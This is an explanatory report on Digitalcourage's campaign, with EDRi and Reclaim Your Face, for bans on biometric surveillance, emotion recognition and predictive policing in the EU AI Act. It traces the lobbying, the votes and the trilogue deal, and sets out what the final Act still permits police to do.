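# Digitalcourage's campaign for biometric surveillance bans in the EU AI Act

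## What is Digitalcourage, and what did it want the EU to ban?

Digitalcourage is a German association, based in Bielefeld, that campaigns for civil rights and data protection. It began in 1987 as FoeBuD, short for a mock-official German name meaning roughly "association for the promotion of moving and unmoving data traffic", and took its present name in 2012. It organises the German BigBrotherAwards, annual negative prizes for privacy offenders.

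Digitalcourage is a small organisation. Its transparency report, *Transparenzbericht* (2025), lists 21 paid staff in December 2024, equivalent to about twelve full-time posts. Members' fees and donations made up about 85 per cent of its €1.3 million income in 2023. A group of that size has little capacity to lobby in Brussels on its own. Digitalcourage belongs to European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, and most of its demands to the EU appear in letters it signed with dozens of other groups. Its own statements are fewer, often older, and sometimes differ from the joint ones.

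The law at issue was the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which became law in 2024. The Act sets rules according to risk. Article 5 bans a short list of uses outright. The next level covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell and authorities may use as long as they meet duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. For some other systems, the only duty is to tell people that AI is being used, and the rest face few rules or none.

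Campaigners cared a great deal about whether a technology was banned or classed as high-risk, because police can legally use a high-risk system if they have the right paperwork. The Commission's draft banned one kind of police facial recognition in Article 5, but with exceptions. *Members of the European Parliament* (2022), an open letter from the European campaign Reclaim Your Face that Digitalcourage signed, argued that these exceptions made matters worse. EU data protection law already ruled out most of these practices, according to the letter, so a list of permitted cases in the new Act would in effect give police the legal basis they had lacked. In *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance*, Ella Jakubowska, EDRi's head of policy, gave a more strategic reason for a ban. She wrote that industry wanted every technology to remain available, and that a ban would set a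 precedent that some should not.

### The three technologies and the bans demanded

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, usually without their taking part, by comparing their faces, gait or other bodily features with a database. AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* (2025) describes the usual purpose as picking specific individuals out of a crowd. Unlocking a phone with one's face or using an ePassport gate does not count.

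The Act distinguishes two forms of identification by timing. In real-time identification, a camera at a station entrance captures each face, software compares it with a watch list, and an officer sees the result almost at once. In retrospective identification, which the Act calls "post", an officer runs last week's footage through similar software. The Commission's draft prohibited only the real-time form, and only for law enforcement. But EDRi's guide *Remote biometric identification* pointed out that retrospective searches were far more common.

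*An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), a joint statement by 114 civil society organisations that Digitalcourage signed, contains the fullest version of the demand. The signatories wanted the ban to bind private companies and all public bodies as well as the police, to cover retrospective use, and to have its exceptions deleted. They also wanted to stop the sale of systems that buyers would foreseeably put to prohibited uses. The 2022 letter left out this point but otherwise repeated the demand for all publicly accessible spaces.

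The petition that ordinary citizens signed, an official EU instrument called a European Citizens' Initiative, was narrower. It asked the Commission to prohibit "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted uses of biometrics", as quoted in rC3 NOWHERE's conference listing *Reclaim Your Face!* (2021). A government could reply that a search for one named suspect under a court order is neither indiscriminate nor arbitrary, an argument that the wording of the later letters ruled out.

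Digitalcourage's own statements on the AI Act were even less precise. When the parties forming Germany's next government came out against biometric surveillance in November 2021, Konstantin Macher of Digitalcourage welcomed it in EDRi's *New German government calls for European ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021). He said governments should reject practices that "treat every person as a potential criminal", invade privacy on a mass scale and amplify discrimination. He did not distinguish between live and recorded footage, or between police and shops, and the precise legal wording comes from the coalition.

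Digitalcourage went further on emotion recognition, which is AI that infers what people feel or intend from biometric data such as facial expression or voice. Developers offer it for uses as different as border control and therapy, according to ÖAW-ITA's *Emotionserkennung als Hoffnungsgebiet für KI?* (2024), a briefing for the Austrian parliament. In the BigBrotherAwards speech *Communication* (2019), two years before the Commission's draft, Rena Tangens of Digitalcourage called on legislators to prohibit speech analysis and AI "for the purposes of assessing personalities, emotions and motivations". She was criticising Precire, a company in Aachen whose software rated job applicants and callers to call centres by how they spoke.

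The joint texts vary more. In 2021 the 114 civil society organisations asked for a complete ban on systems that are claimed to infer emotions or mental states from data about the body or behaviour, and a separate ban on inferring character or political views from bodily data. In May 2022 the Reclaim Your Face signatories asked Parliament only to "properly address the risks" of emotion recognition, which could leave it legal. During the final negotiations Digitalcourage signed ARTICLE 19's *EU: AI Act negotiators must not trade away our rights*, an open letter from 60 organisations. By then the dispute had narrowed to policing and migration, where governments wanted to keep tools such as AI "lie detectors".

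Predictive policing is software that estimates who is likely to offend, or where and when crime is likely to happen. AlgorithmWatch's *Predictive Policing* adds that the term has no legal definition and favours the product by presupposing that its predictions work. The 114 civil society organisations wanted to prohibit police and criminal justice authorities from using AI "to make predictions, profiles or risk assessments for the purpose of predicting crimes". This wording covers forecasts about places as well as people. The evidence for Digitalcourage's position on such software consists of this statement and the later open letter, both of which it signed but did not write alone.

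It had, however, criticised the idea behind the software. Digitalcourage's *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neustrukturierung des Polizeirechts des Freistaates Sachsen“* (2018), a submission on a police bill in the state of Saxony, distinguished prevention from what it called pre-emption. It described prevention as dealing with the causes of crime or informing the public about risks. Pre-emptive measures, it argued, only try to act before an offence, and the police hope they have a preventive effect but have not demonstrated one. Digitalcourage was writing about cameras, phone surveillance and ankle tags, but the objection extends easily to crime forecasts.

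### Earlier protests in Saxony and at German stations

Digitalcourage also opposed the facial recognition in the Saxon bill, more than two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The state government wanted to let police use cameras with automated face matching within 30 kilometres of the Polish and Czech borders. Digitalcourage put the affected area at 30 to 50 per cent of Saxony, reaching as far as Dresden and Chemnitz, and warned of a kind of permanent police state of emergency there. It cited police statistics showing that recorded offences along the border had fallen from 20,250 in 2015 to 18,052 in 2016. The government had shown no evidence that its existing number-plate readers were inadequate.

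The association wanted the legislature to stop the bill altogether. Two other EDRi members joined its protest, Iuridicum Remedium in the Czech Republic and the Panoptykon Foundation in Poland. Citizens of both countries would also have passed the cameras. Sebastian Lisken of Digitalcourage described the joint protest in *EDRi members in joint protest against "surveillance zone" in Saxony* (2018), a guest post for EDRi.

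They lost, and Saxony enacted the power in 2019, with an expiry date at the end of 2023. In *Evaluation des § 59 des Sächsischen Polizeivollzugsdienstgesetzes im Kabinett vorgestellt* (2023), the state's interior ministry (Sächsisches Staatsministerium des Innern) described it as a tool against serious cross-border crime that let officers look for people already listed for police observation.

The next protest, in January 2020, was more successful. The German interior ministry was planning automated facial recognition at 135 railway stations and 14 airports, and an alliance called Gesichtserkennung stoppen ("stop facial recognition") demanded a national ban instead. FIfF's *Bündnis fordert Verbot automatisierter Gesichtserkennung* (2020), a press release from an association of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility, names five members: FIfF itself, Digitale Freiheit, the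 Chaos Computer Club, Digitale Gesellschaft and Digitalcourage. The arguments in the release come from speakers for every member except Digitalcourage. FIfF's *Europäische Bürgerinitiative für eine Zukunft ohne biometrische Massenüberwachung* (2021) records that the ministry shelved the plan for the time being. In May 2020, before the Commission released its draft, EDRi published a position paper calling for a ban on biometric mass surveillance across Europe.

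### The arguments for a ban

The loss of anonymity comes first in nearly all of these texts. A camera with face matching can attach a name to a stranger whom a conventional camera would only record. People can't leave their face at home as they can a phone, or change it like a password if a database of faces leaks. Digitalcourage relied here on a 2017 warning from Germany's data protection authorities that such cameras could entirely destroy the freedom to move anonymously in public.

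Elisabeth Niekrenz of Digitale Gesellschaft argued in FIfF's press release that people who fear being recorded automatically will, if in doubt, stay away from a demonstration. The Reclaim Your Face signatories pointed to Russia, Serbia and Hong Kong, where the authorities had used remote identification against protesters and opponents, or where fear of it had been enough to deter them. These cases show what a hostile government can do with the technology, but they are weaker evidence of how many people in Bielefeld would skip a march because of a camera. Neither text gives a figure for that.

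Such systems can discriminate in more than one way. Facial recognition may misidentify women and people of colour more often, as Viktor Schlüter of Digitale Freiheit complained in 2020. Predictive policing relies on historical crime data, which reflect where officers have patrolled and whom they have stopped, so its forecasts can send officers back to the same streets. Tangens made a related point about Precire, a company that had used speeches by board members of 30 large German companies to train a tool for assessing managers. The tool would therefore favour candidates who sounded like the people already in charge.

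The best-known figure in the argument from error comes from a facial recognition test that the interior ministry and the federal police ran at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2018. According to FIfF, the software wrongly matched more than one person in 200, which would have meant about 600 false alarms a day at that station alone. These figures imply somewhat fewer than 120,000 passers-by a day. If ten of them were wanted and the system caught all ten, officers would face about 610 alarms, of which fewer than 2 per cent would be correct. If all 149 stations and airports in the ministry's plan had had as much traffic as Südkreuz, there would have been nearly 90,000 false alarms a day.

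The calculation is sound, but it depends on a rate measured in 2018, which can fall. With software a hundred times more accurate, Südkreuz would produce six false alarms a day, and most of the 16 alarms in the same example would be correct. Errors would then justify careful checks by officers, but hardly a ban. The calculation also assumes live scanning of a crowd. A retrospective search for one suspect produces fewer alarms, but a mistake can do more damage by putting an innocent person at the centre of an investigation. The Reclaim Your Face signatories cited such wrongful arrests.

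Better accuracy does not weaken the argument about anonymity and arguably strengthens it, since a system that never errs can identify everybody. The Chaos Computer Club made the same point about Südkreuz, in a passage Digitalcourage quoted with approval, saying that the technical failures were real but the far greater problem was the technology itself. The argument about deterrence holds for the same reason. The argument about discrimination holds in part, because engineers can narrow the gap in error rates between groups but don't decide whose names go on a watch list or which neighbourhoods get the cameras.

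Emotion recognition differs slightly, because its critics doubt that there is much to measure. Tangens found no evidence linking the way applicants speak to how well they later do the job. But she conceded that software might detect stress or insecurity in a caller's voice, and she wanted it banned even if it worked, because companies could analyze callers without their noticing and gain power over them.

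A last argument is that cameras and databases remain after an election, and a new majority can change the list of people or offences they are used for. Digitalcourage made a similar point in 2018 when it complained that legislators keep extending surveillance powers and hardly ever withdraw them once the original threat has passed. Hungary has since provided an example by passing a law that allows facial recognition to monitor Pride events, a use that legal experts consider illegal under the AI Act, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. But the example also weakens the case for a complete ban, because a government willing to ignore the Act's existing limits might ignore a ban as well. A ban would mainly make it less likely that the equipment is already in place.

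### The case for narrow use

Supporters of police use argue from proportionality, the test European courts apply when the state interferes with a fundamental right. A measure must serve a legitimate aim, be suited to it and go no further than necessary, and its benefits must outweigh the loss of liberty. Most supporters do not defend the permanent scanning of crowds. In their view, a judge could allow a search for an abducted child at one station for one afternoon and refuse a permanent network of cameras. The EU's member states opposed the general ban that Parliament wanted, and the final law kept exceptions for such cases.

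The BDK, a federation of German detectives, made a more practical argument about searching the internet for a suspect's face. It said it made no sense for the police to do without a method that investigative research networks were free to use, but added that it did not want "conditions like those in China", according to Biometric Update's *Draft bill allowing German police to search web with facial recognition panned*. Police views differ, however. At a Bundestag hearing covered in heise online's *Data protection amendment*, police and activists both supported banning facial recognition in public spaces. Some researchers have taken a position in between. Those presented in *Facial recognition*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, recommended a moratorium for public spaces in Germany but did not object to using a face to unlock a device.

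Digitalcourage had answered the point about judges in its Saxon submission. It called judicial approval a useful and often necessary extra safeguard, but said that approval could not make a constitutionally doubtful power acceptable. It argued that judges see only the file the police give them, decide under time pressure, and very rarely refuse. The first two observations are harder to dismiss than the third, which is ambiguous because judges would also rarely refuse if the police applied only in strong cases.

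The disagreement is sharpest over live identification, because even an order to find one abducted child requires the system to scan every face that passes. The case for court-approved use is strongest for retrospective searches, which can start from a single image of one suspect. The 114 civil society organisations nevertheless held that retrospective use could be "equally harmful", because the police can decide months after a demonstration to use stored footage to find out who was there.

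## How did Digitalcourage and its allies lobby between 2021 and 2024?

Digitalcourage lobbied mainly through Reclaim Your Face, a European coalition that EDRi coordinated. The coalition collected signatures, wrote open letters and met members of the European Parliament working on the Act. Digitalcourage was not among the twelve member organisations that Reclaim Your Face named when it began in November 2020. By 1 February 2021 it had given the campaign €2,000, and it appears on the later member lists.

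### The citizens' initiative

Organisers of a European Citizens' Initiative normally have twelve months to collect one million signatures, and they must reach a minimum number in each of at least seven countries. Each country's minimum depends on its number of seats in the European Parliament. Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?* explains that if the organisers succeed, the Commission must meet them and publish a formal reply. The Commission does not have to propose the law they want.

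The Commission also checks each initiative before anyone can sign it. According to the Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.1.2021 on the request for registration* (2021), the organisers' first version asked for a recommendation, infringement proceedings and research, but an initiative can only request a proposal for legislation. The organisers sent an amended version, the Commission registered it in January 2021, and signing began on 17 February.

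Digitalcourage gave €2,000 of the €46,786 in funding that the organisers listed up to August 2021, and the rest came from EDRi. In Germany, Digitalcourage led the campaign with the Chaos Computer Club and Digitale Gesellschaft, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022). The three worked with more than 16 organisations and held over 14 events. Almost 30,000 Germans signed, well over a third of the EU total. The coalition reported the German results as a joint effort, so it is unclear how much Digitalcourage contributed to them.

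People signed quickly at first. By the end of February 2021, less than two weeks after the start, the counter on Reclaim Your Face's *The future must be ours to shape* showed 31,284 signatures. Signing then slowed, and the campaign's next archived figure, from early May 2022, was 70,864. By then the Commission had moved the deadline to 1 August 2022 because of the pandemic. Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?* records a final count of 78,092, just under 8 per cent of the threshold.

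The campaign probably gathered fewer signatures because it refused to buy targeted advertising on social media, which it regarded as a form of surveillance. Reclaim Your Face noted that only six of about 90 initiatives had ever reached a million signatures, and that all six had used such advertising. It also had to ask signatories for personal data, which was awkward for a privacy campaign. National authorities verified the data, and Germans had to give their full address and date of birth.

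The shortfall meant that the Commission had no legal duty to reply to the organisers. This mattered less politically than it might have, because the Commission was already preparing the AI Act, and Parliament could try to add a ban to it. The campaign kept citing the number of signatures in its letters. It also quoted an unnamed insider at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, who called the petition the "most politically powerful ECI ever", though anonymous praise published by the campaign itself is weak evidence of influence.

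### From the Commission's draft to the 2022 letter

In April 2021, shortly before the Commission presented its draft, 51 organisations wrote to Didier Reynders, the commissioner for justice, asking him to prohibit biometric mass surveillance. Then 61 members of Parliament, from groups on the left, in the centre and on the far right, sent the Commission two letters. Reclaim Your Face welcomed these letters as support for its campaign.

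The draft of 21 April partly met the campaigners' demands. It banned some uses of remote biometric identification, which the Commission had planned only to treat as high-risk in an earlier policy paper. But the exceptions were wide enough to cover a search for people smuggling exotic plants, according to EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023). Reclaim Your Face later claimed credit for getting the ban mentioned at all. The Commission had also heard the same demand from 61 elected politicians, whose influence is hard to separate from that of the campaigners who had lobbied them.

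The campaign gained more powerful allies during 2021. In June the EU's data protection authorities called for a ban on automated recognition of human features in public spaces. In October Parliament adopted a non-binding report on AI in criminal law that demanded a ban on police use of biometric data where it leads to mass surveillance in public. Members of the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group in Parliament, had tried to weaken the report. Reclaim Your Face's *Our voices have been heard* reports that many of the coalition's organisations helped defeat the attempt.

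In November 2021 the Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats agreed to form a government in Germany. In their coalition agreement, they promised to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces through EU law and rejected the use of biometric recording for surveillance. AlgorithmWatch (2024) later quoted both commitments back to members of the Bundestag. Konstantin Macher of Digitalcourage had welcomed the announcement, and Reclaim Your Face listed it among its successes in Germany, but without explaining how the campaign had brought it about. The campaign may have had influence through the youth wing of the Social Democrats, which was one of its official supporters.

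Later that month Digitalcourage signed the joint statement by 114 civil society organisations. Ten other groups, including EDRi and AlgorithmWatch, had drafted it. Besides the bans on identification, emotion recognition and crime prediction, the signatories wanted to prohibit:

- biometric systems that sort people by protected characteristics such as ethnicity, or that track or judge them by category in public spaces
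- the profiling of migrants in ways that restrict the right to seek asylum

They also made demands about systems that would remain legal. Authorities and companies would have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it and enter each use in a public database. People would have a right to an explanation of decisions, and public interest organisations could file complaints. Lawmakers had designed the list of high-risk systems so that the EU could extend it later, and the signatories wanted the same for the list of bans.

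The letter of 10 May 2022 had the narrower purpose of proposing changes to Article 5 while Parliament's committees were preparing their amendments. The 53 organisations behind it, again including Digitalcourage, asked members to widen the ban on remote identification and delete its exceptions. They also suggested defining "remote" to cover cameras or other devices far enough away to scan several people, possibly without their knowledge. Under this definition, a shop could not escape the ban by putting up a warning notice. The letter also contained the weaker request on emotion recognition but did not mention predictive policing.

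The same month, both of Parliament's lead negotiators backed a ban. One of them, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, promised to propose a more comprehensive version and called remote identification "clearly highly intrusive". Reclaim Your Face attributed this support to its meetings with members, the letter and several newspaper articles. The timing and the meetings make it plausible that the campaign had some influence, but Tudorache may have reached his view independently, for example from the data protection authorities' opinion.

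### Parliament's vote in June 2023

The committees agreed on a text in May 2023 after a year and a half of negotiations. It would ban live identification in public spaces outright. It would also ban retrospective identification, except by police with a judge's approval. The text would ban emotion recognition only by police, border authorities, employers and schools.

Parliament adopted this position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* reports. Shortly before the vote, the EPP had tried unsuccessfully to allow live facial recognition after terrorist attacks or in searches for missing people, although its negotiators had accepted the committee text.

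The 499 votes were for Parliament's position on the whole Act, and the biometric bans had much less support. Members voted separately on several of them, with majorities of between 38 and 94, according to EDRi. The closest result would have been reversed if about 20 members had changed sides. Some further demands failed, including a proposal to ban the automated analysis of behaviour in public, which lost by 277 votes to 306, according to Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023).

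Breyer, a member of Parliament for the German Pirate Party, called the ban on live facial recognition "a historic success for the civil rights movement". He was not a neutral observer, since Reclaim Your Face listed him as a supporter. Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023) credited the Greens with other parts of the text. Breyer also mentioned a petition of 250,000 people, and EDRi wrote of a quarter of a million supporters. These figures are more than three times the final count of the official citizens' initiative, so they must include other forms of support.

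There is better evidence that the campaigners had access to the people writing the law. Towards the end of the later negotiations, ten members of Parliament hosted an event with 20 organisations from the coalition, according to Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*. One of the hosts was Brando Benifei, the Italian Social Democrat who led the negotiations with Tudorache. But politicians also invite campaigners who already agree with them. Lobbying could have changed the outcome of votes with majorities as small as 38, although none of the politicians' statements mentions Digitalcourage.

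### What the member states wanted

Parliament now had to agree a final text with the Council, which represents member state governments, in closed negotiations called the trilogue, which also include the Commission. In late 2022 the Council had adopted a looser position than the Commission's, with more exceptions for police and a general exemption for national security. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, analysed more than 100 internal documents from meetings of the governments' ambassadors. In November 2022 the French representative had insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs".

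In September 2023 Digitalcourage was among the 115 organisations and individuals that signed Amnesty International's *EU policymakers*, a joint statement on police technology. It was the most detailed of the three texts on policing and migration. The signatories wanted the ban on remote identification to apply at borders and around migrant detention centres, and the ban on predictive policing to cover forecasts about places as well as people. They asked for a ban on exporting systems that would be illegal in the EU. They also wanted the law to require police and migration authorities to register high-risk systems publicly like everyone else, and to remove the exemption for national security.

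Two months later, 15 organisations wrote directly to the member states in ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023). EDRi signed this letter. Digitalcourage did not, but it did sign the open letter from 60 organisations that opposed AI "lie detectors" during the same negotiations.

The Council's wishes for the last round became public when a German news site published its proposed text. Henning, in *The Member States' Wish List*, compared it with Parliament's position. On all four technologies below, the governments offered less than Parliament wanted:

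| Technology | Joint statement, September 2023 | Parliament, June 2023 | Council proposal, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public | Ban for everyone | Ban for everyone | Ban for police only, with exceptions for certain victims, threats and 19 types of offence |
| Retrospective identification in public | Ban for everyone | Ban, except for police with a judge's approval | Legal as high-risk, with a duty to notify authorities |
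| Emotion recognition | Complete ban | Ban for police, border authorities, employers and schools | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Predictive policing | Complete ban | Ban | Ban on investigating a person solely because of a prediction, without other grounds or human assessment |

The governments' main reason for resisting complete bans was police work. Spain, then chairing the Council's meetings, called predictive policing "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". Ireland, Finland and the Czech Republic also argued against a complete ban. Greece wanted prisons and border zones excluded from any ban on live identification. France, Italy, Hungary and four other countries asked for a longer list of offences.

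### Germany's role in the Council

There is less evidence of what the German government did about its promise. EDRi wrote in June 2023 that Germany and Austria had "openly disagreed" with the Council's plans for wide use of biometric surveillance. Maggiore and colleagues name 19 governments that pushed for looser rules on at least one point, and Germany is not among them, which is consistent with EDRi's account. But they do not describe any German effort to get a ban.

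Germany did press its case on another part of the Act, joining France and Italy before the final round in calling for fewer rules on foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. In early 2024 the media reported that Germany and France still had reservations about the agreed text, according to Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*. France had wanted more freedom for the police, so the reported reservations are little evidence of Germany's position on facial recognition. The German coalition parties had promised to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces. The text did not do so, but Germany and the other member states approved it in February 2024.

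### The December deal and the final vote

The last round of the trilogue began on 6 December 2023 and lasted more than 30 hours. An official who was there told Maggiore and colleagues that negotiators only got to the bans at six in the morning. Parliament's side was divided. Tudorache had promised the campaign a wider ban the year before, but according to Henning, he apparently supported the Council's demands, at least for a time, while Benifei opposed them.

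The deal allowed police, with a court's approval, to use live identification to look for certain victims and suspects or to prevent terrorist attacks. EDRi acknowledged that these conditions were narrower than the governments had wanted. The list of offences shrank from 19 in the Council's proposal to 16. The governments largely got their way on emotion recognition, which was banned only in workplaces and education. Retrospective identification stayed legal for targeted searches. According to early reports, these searches could target only people already convicted or suspected of a serious crime.

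Patrick Breyer complained in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* that this last limit, the restriction to serious crimes, was lost when officials turned the political deal into legal text. He warned that police could run facial recognition on camera footage to find people accused of trespassing or spraying graffiti. Several lawmakers replied to such criticism by pointing to the safeguards they had added. In AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), campaigners from several organisations answered that police could easily get around them. They read one passage as allowing a search on suspicion of any crime, a lower threshold than under existing data protection law.

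Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Pirate Party's members had announced they would vote against it because, in their view, the trilogue had completely changed Parliament's position on biometric surveillance. The Council gave its final approval in May, as Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* reports.

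The campaigners claimed their clearest successes outside the list of bans. In the same joint analysis, they wrote that they had persuaded the EU institutions to require fundamental rights impact assessments and to make public authorities register their use of high-risk systems. Digitalcourage is not among the contributors named there, but it had signed both demands in November 2021, when the Commission's draft contained neither. These specific additions are easier to trace to the campaign than a general ban that many others also wanted. Police and migration authorities, however, only have to register their systems in a non-public part of the database.

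## What does the final AI Act still allow the police to do?

The final AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), lets police in the European Union identify passers-by live for three purposes, if their country has passed a law allowing it. They may also search recorded footage for a suspect in any crime, under looser conditions that will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Live identification

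Article 5, reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, prohibits the use of real-time identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. Companies may still sell live facial recognition to the police because this ban, unlike every other in the article, does not cover putting the system on the market. The 114 civil society organisations had wanted to stop such sales.

The ban has three exceptions:

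- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a present or foreseeable terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a person suspected of a serious crime

For the third purpose, the offence must belong to one of 16 categories and carry a maximum prison sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. The list, in the European Commission's *Annex II*, includes terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, sabotage and environmental crime. It includes robbery only if it is organised or armed, and does not include ordinary theft.

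Before using a system, the police must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. They also need approval for each search from a court or an independent administrative authority, which must be satisfied that the search is necessary and proportionate, and must limit it to a certain period, area and group of people. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

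The police may also postpone registration in an emergency. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), a guide for campaigners, assumes they may postpone the rights assessment too, but Article 5 contains no such exception. The police must report each use afterwards to the data protection authority and to the national body that enforces the Act. They may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone solely because the software found a match.

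All of this applies only where a member state has passed a law permitting live identification. Without one, police use remains illegal. The law must specify which purposes and offences it covers, and it can be narrower than the Act. For example, a parliament could allow only searches for missing people, or drop the emergency rule.

The ban does not cover certain places and users. According to EDRi, the Act's definition of publicly accessible spaces excludes borders and migration detention centres, which Digitalcourage and the other signatories of the September 2023 statement had specifically wanted to include. The ban also does not apply to shops and other private companies. EDRi argued that the Act nevertheless treats their use of remote identification as already prohibited, citing a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. But the recital only mentions that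 national data protection authorities have issued decisions against such use. That helps someone who wants to complain about a supermarket, but a ban in Article 5 would have been clearer.

### Searches of recorded footage

The Act treats retrospective identification as high-risk. The European Union's *Annex III* (2024) lists biometric systems as high-risk "in so far as their use is permitted" under other EU or national law, so police permission to use them must come from those laws rather than from the Act. The Act adds conditions, most of them in Article 26(10).

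Under this paragraph, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, police who use such a system to search for a suspect or a convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The authorisation can come from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to judicial review. Unlike Article 5's rules on live identification, the paragraph does not require the administrative authority to be independent. It also does not list offences or set a minimum sentence.

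The police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect", as long as they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption covers one of the most obvious uses of the software, putting a name to an unknown face on a recording. According to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'*, Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member of the European Parliament, complained that searches without court approval had not been part of the December 2023 deal.

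Article 26(10) also forbids police to use retrospective identification "in an untargeted way, without any link" to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or a specific missing person. It is unclear how much this rules out. If one person at a demonstration threw a bottle, the police could argue that searching all the footage has a link to an offence. Under the stricter Recital 95, searches should be limited to specific people, places and periods, and to a closed set of legally acquired footage. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article, but a recital does not itself create a duty.

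### A station camera, live and an hour later

Suppose police are looking for a man they suspect of stealing a suitcase. They have his photograph, and a camera films everyone who enters the local station.

If software compares each face with the photograph as people walk in, the rules on live identification apply. Theft is not on the list of offences, so no court could approve the search, even in a country that has passed the necessary law. If the man were suspected of armed robbery, a court could approve a search of that station for a limited time, as long as the national law covered armed robbery and the maximum sentence was at least four years.

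If officers run the recording through the same software an hour later, suspicion of theft is enough, and Article 26(10) gives them 48 hours to ask for approval. They do not need approval to identify an unknown thief by comparing his face in footage of the theft with a police database.

The software scans the same passengers whether the police run the search live or an hour later. The April 2024 joint analysis, published by AlgorithmWatch, called it "a big error" to assume that the extra time reduces the harm. The delay does mean that officers can no longer stop a passenger at the gate because of a false match. But it does little to protect anonymity, since the recording still shows who was at the station and when.

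The boundary between the two sets of rules is also vague. Identification is live if there is no "significant delay", and the Act doesn't say how long that is. An hour would probably count as one. Recital 95 says the conditions for retrospective searches should not become a way around the ban, which would be an argument against a system that waits a few minutes before comparing faces.

German police used live identification around Frankfurt's station in summer 2025. A motion in the Bundestag called this the bursting of a dam and warned that permitting live identification in public spaces would end the right to anonymity there.

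### The other partial bans

Article 5 bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Police and border authorities may still use such systems, subject to the rules for high-risk systems. In 2019, Rena Tangens criticised Precire for its use on job applicants and on customers who phone call centres. The ban may well cover the analysis of applicants' emotions, but it is unlikely to protect the customers, because they are neither at work nor in education.

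The ban on crime prediction applies to software that assesses how likely a person is to offend "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on personality traits. It does not cover forecasts of where crimes will occur, and the word "solely" leaves room for systems that combine a profile with other evidence. The Act also explicitly permits software that helps a human assess someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on verifiable facts linked to the crime.

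Biometric categorisation means sorting people into groups by their faces or other bodily features. The Act bans systems that do this to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. EDRi pointed out that gender, health and disability are missing from the list. The ban also exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired images, and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", which could cover a good deal of police work.

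The ban on scraping is broader. No one, including the police, may use AI to build or expand a facial recognition database through the untargeted collection of faces from the internet or security cameras. EDRi gave Clearview AI, which sells searches of such a database, as an example of what the ban covers. The meanings of "untargeted" and "database" are open to dispute, and the Bundestag's research service examined both terms in 2025, when the German government wanted to let authorities search the internet for faces.

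The table compares the results with the campaign's demands and with Parliament's position. The demands come from the joint statements that Digitalcourage signed.

| Technology | What the campaign demanded | What Parliament adopted in 2023 | What the Act says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public | Ban for everyone, without exceptions | Ban for everyone | Ban for law enforcement, with three exceptions that need a national law |
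| Retrospective identification in public | Ban for everyone | Ban, except for police with a judge's approval | Legal as high-risk, usually with approval within 48 hours |
| Emotion recognition | Complete ban | Ban for police, border authorities, employers and schools | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Predictive policing | Complete ban, including forecasts about places | Ban | Ban on assessing individuals solely by profiling or personality traits |
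| Biometric categorisation | Ban on sorting people by protected characteristics | Ban for sensitive characteristics, including gender and ethnicity | Ban for six characteristics, with an exception for law enforcement |

None of these rules applies to AI that authorities or companies develop or use solely for national security. A police force investigating a robbery could not rely on this exclusion, but an intelligence service could, in principle, run live facial recognition at a station without following Article 5. The April 2024 analysis argued that the EU treaties and the case law of the European Court of Justice require a case-by-case assessment, and that such a general exclusion contradicts them. It also noted that the Act does not stop European companies from exporting systems that are banned in the EU.

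### What has changed since 2024

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission published its interpretation of them, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). The guidelines are not binding and each case needs its own assessment, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Authorities could enforce the bans from August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that none had announced any action under them about a year after they took effect.

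The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that July the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It delayed the main duties for biometric systems and the other uses listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027. The EU's stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

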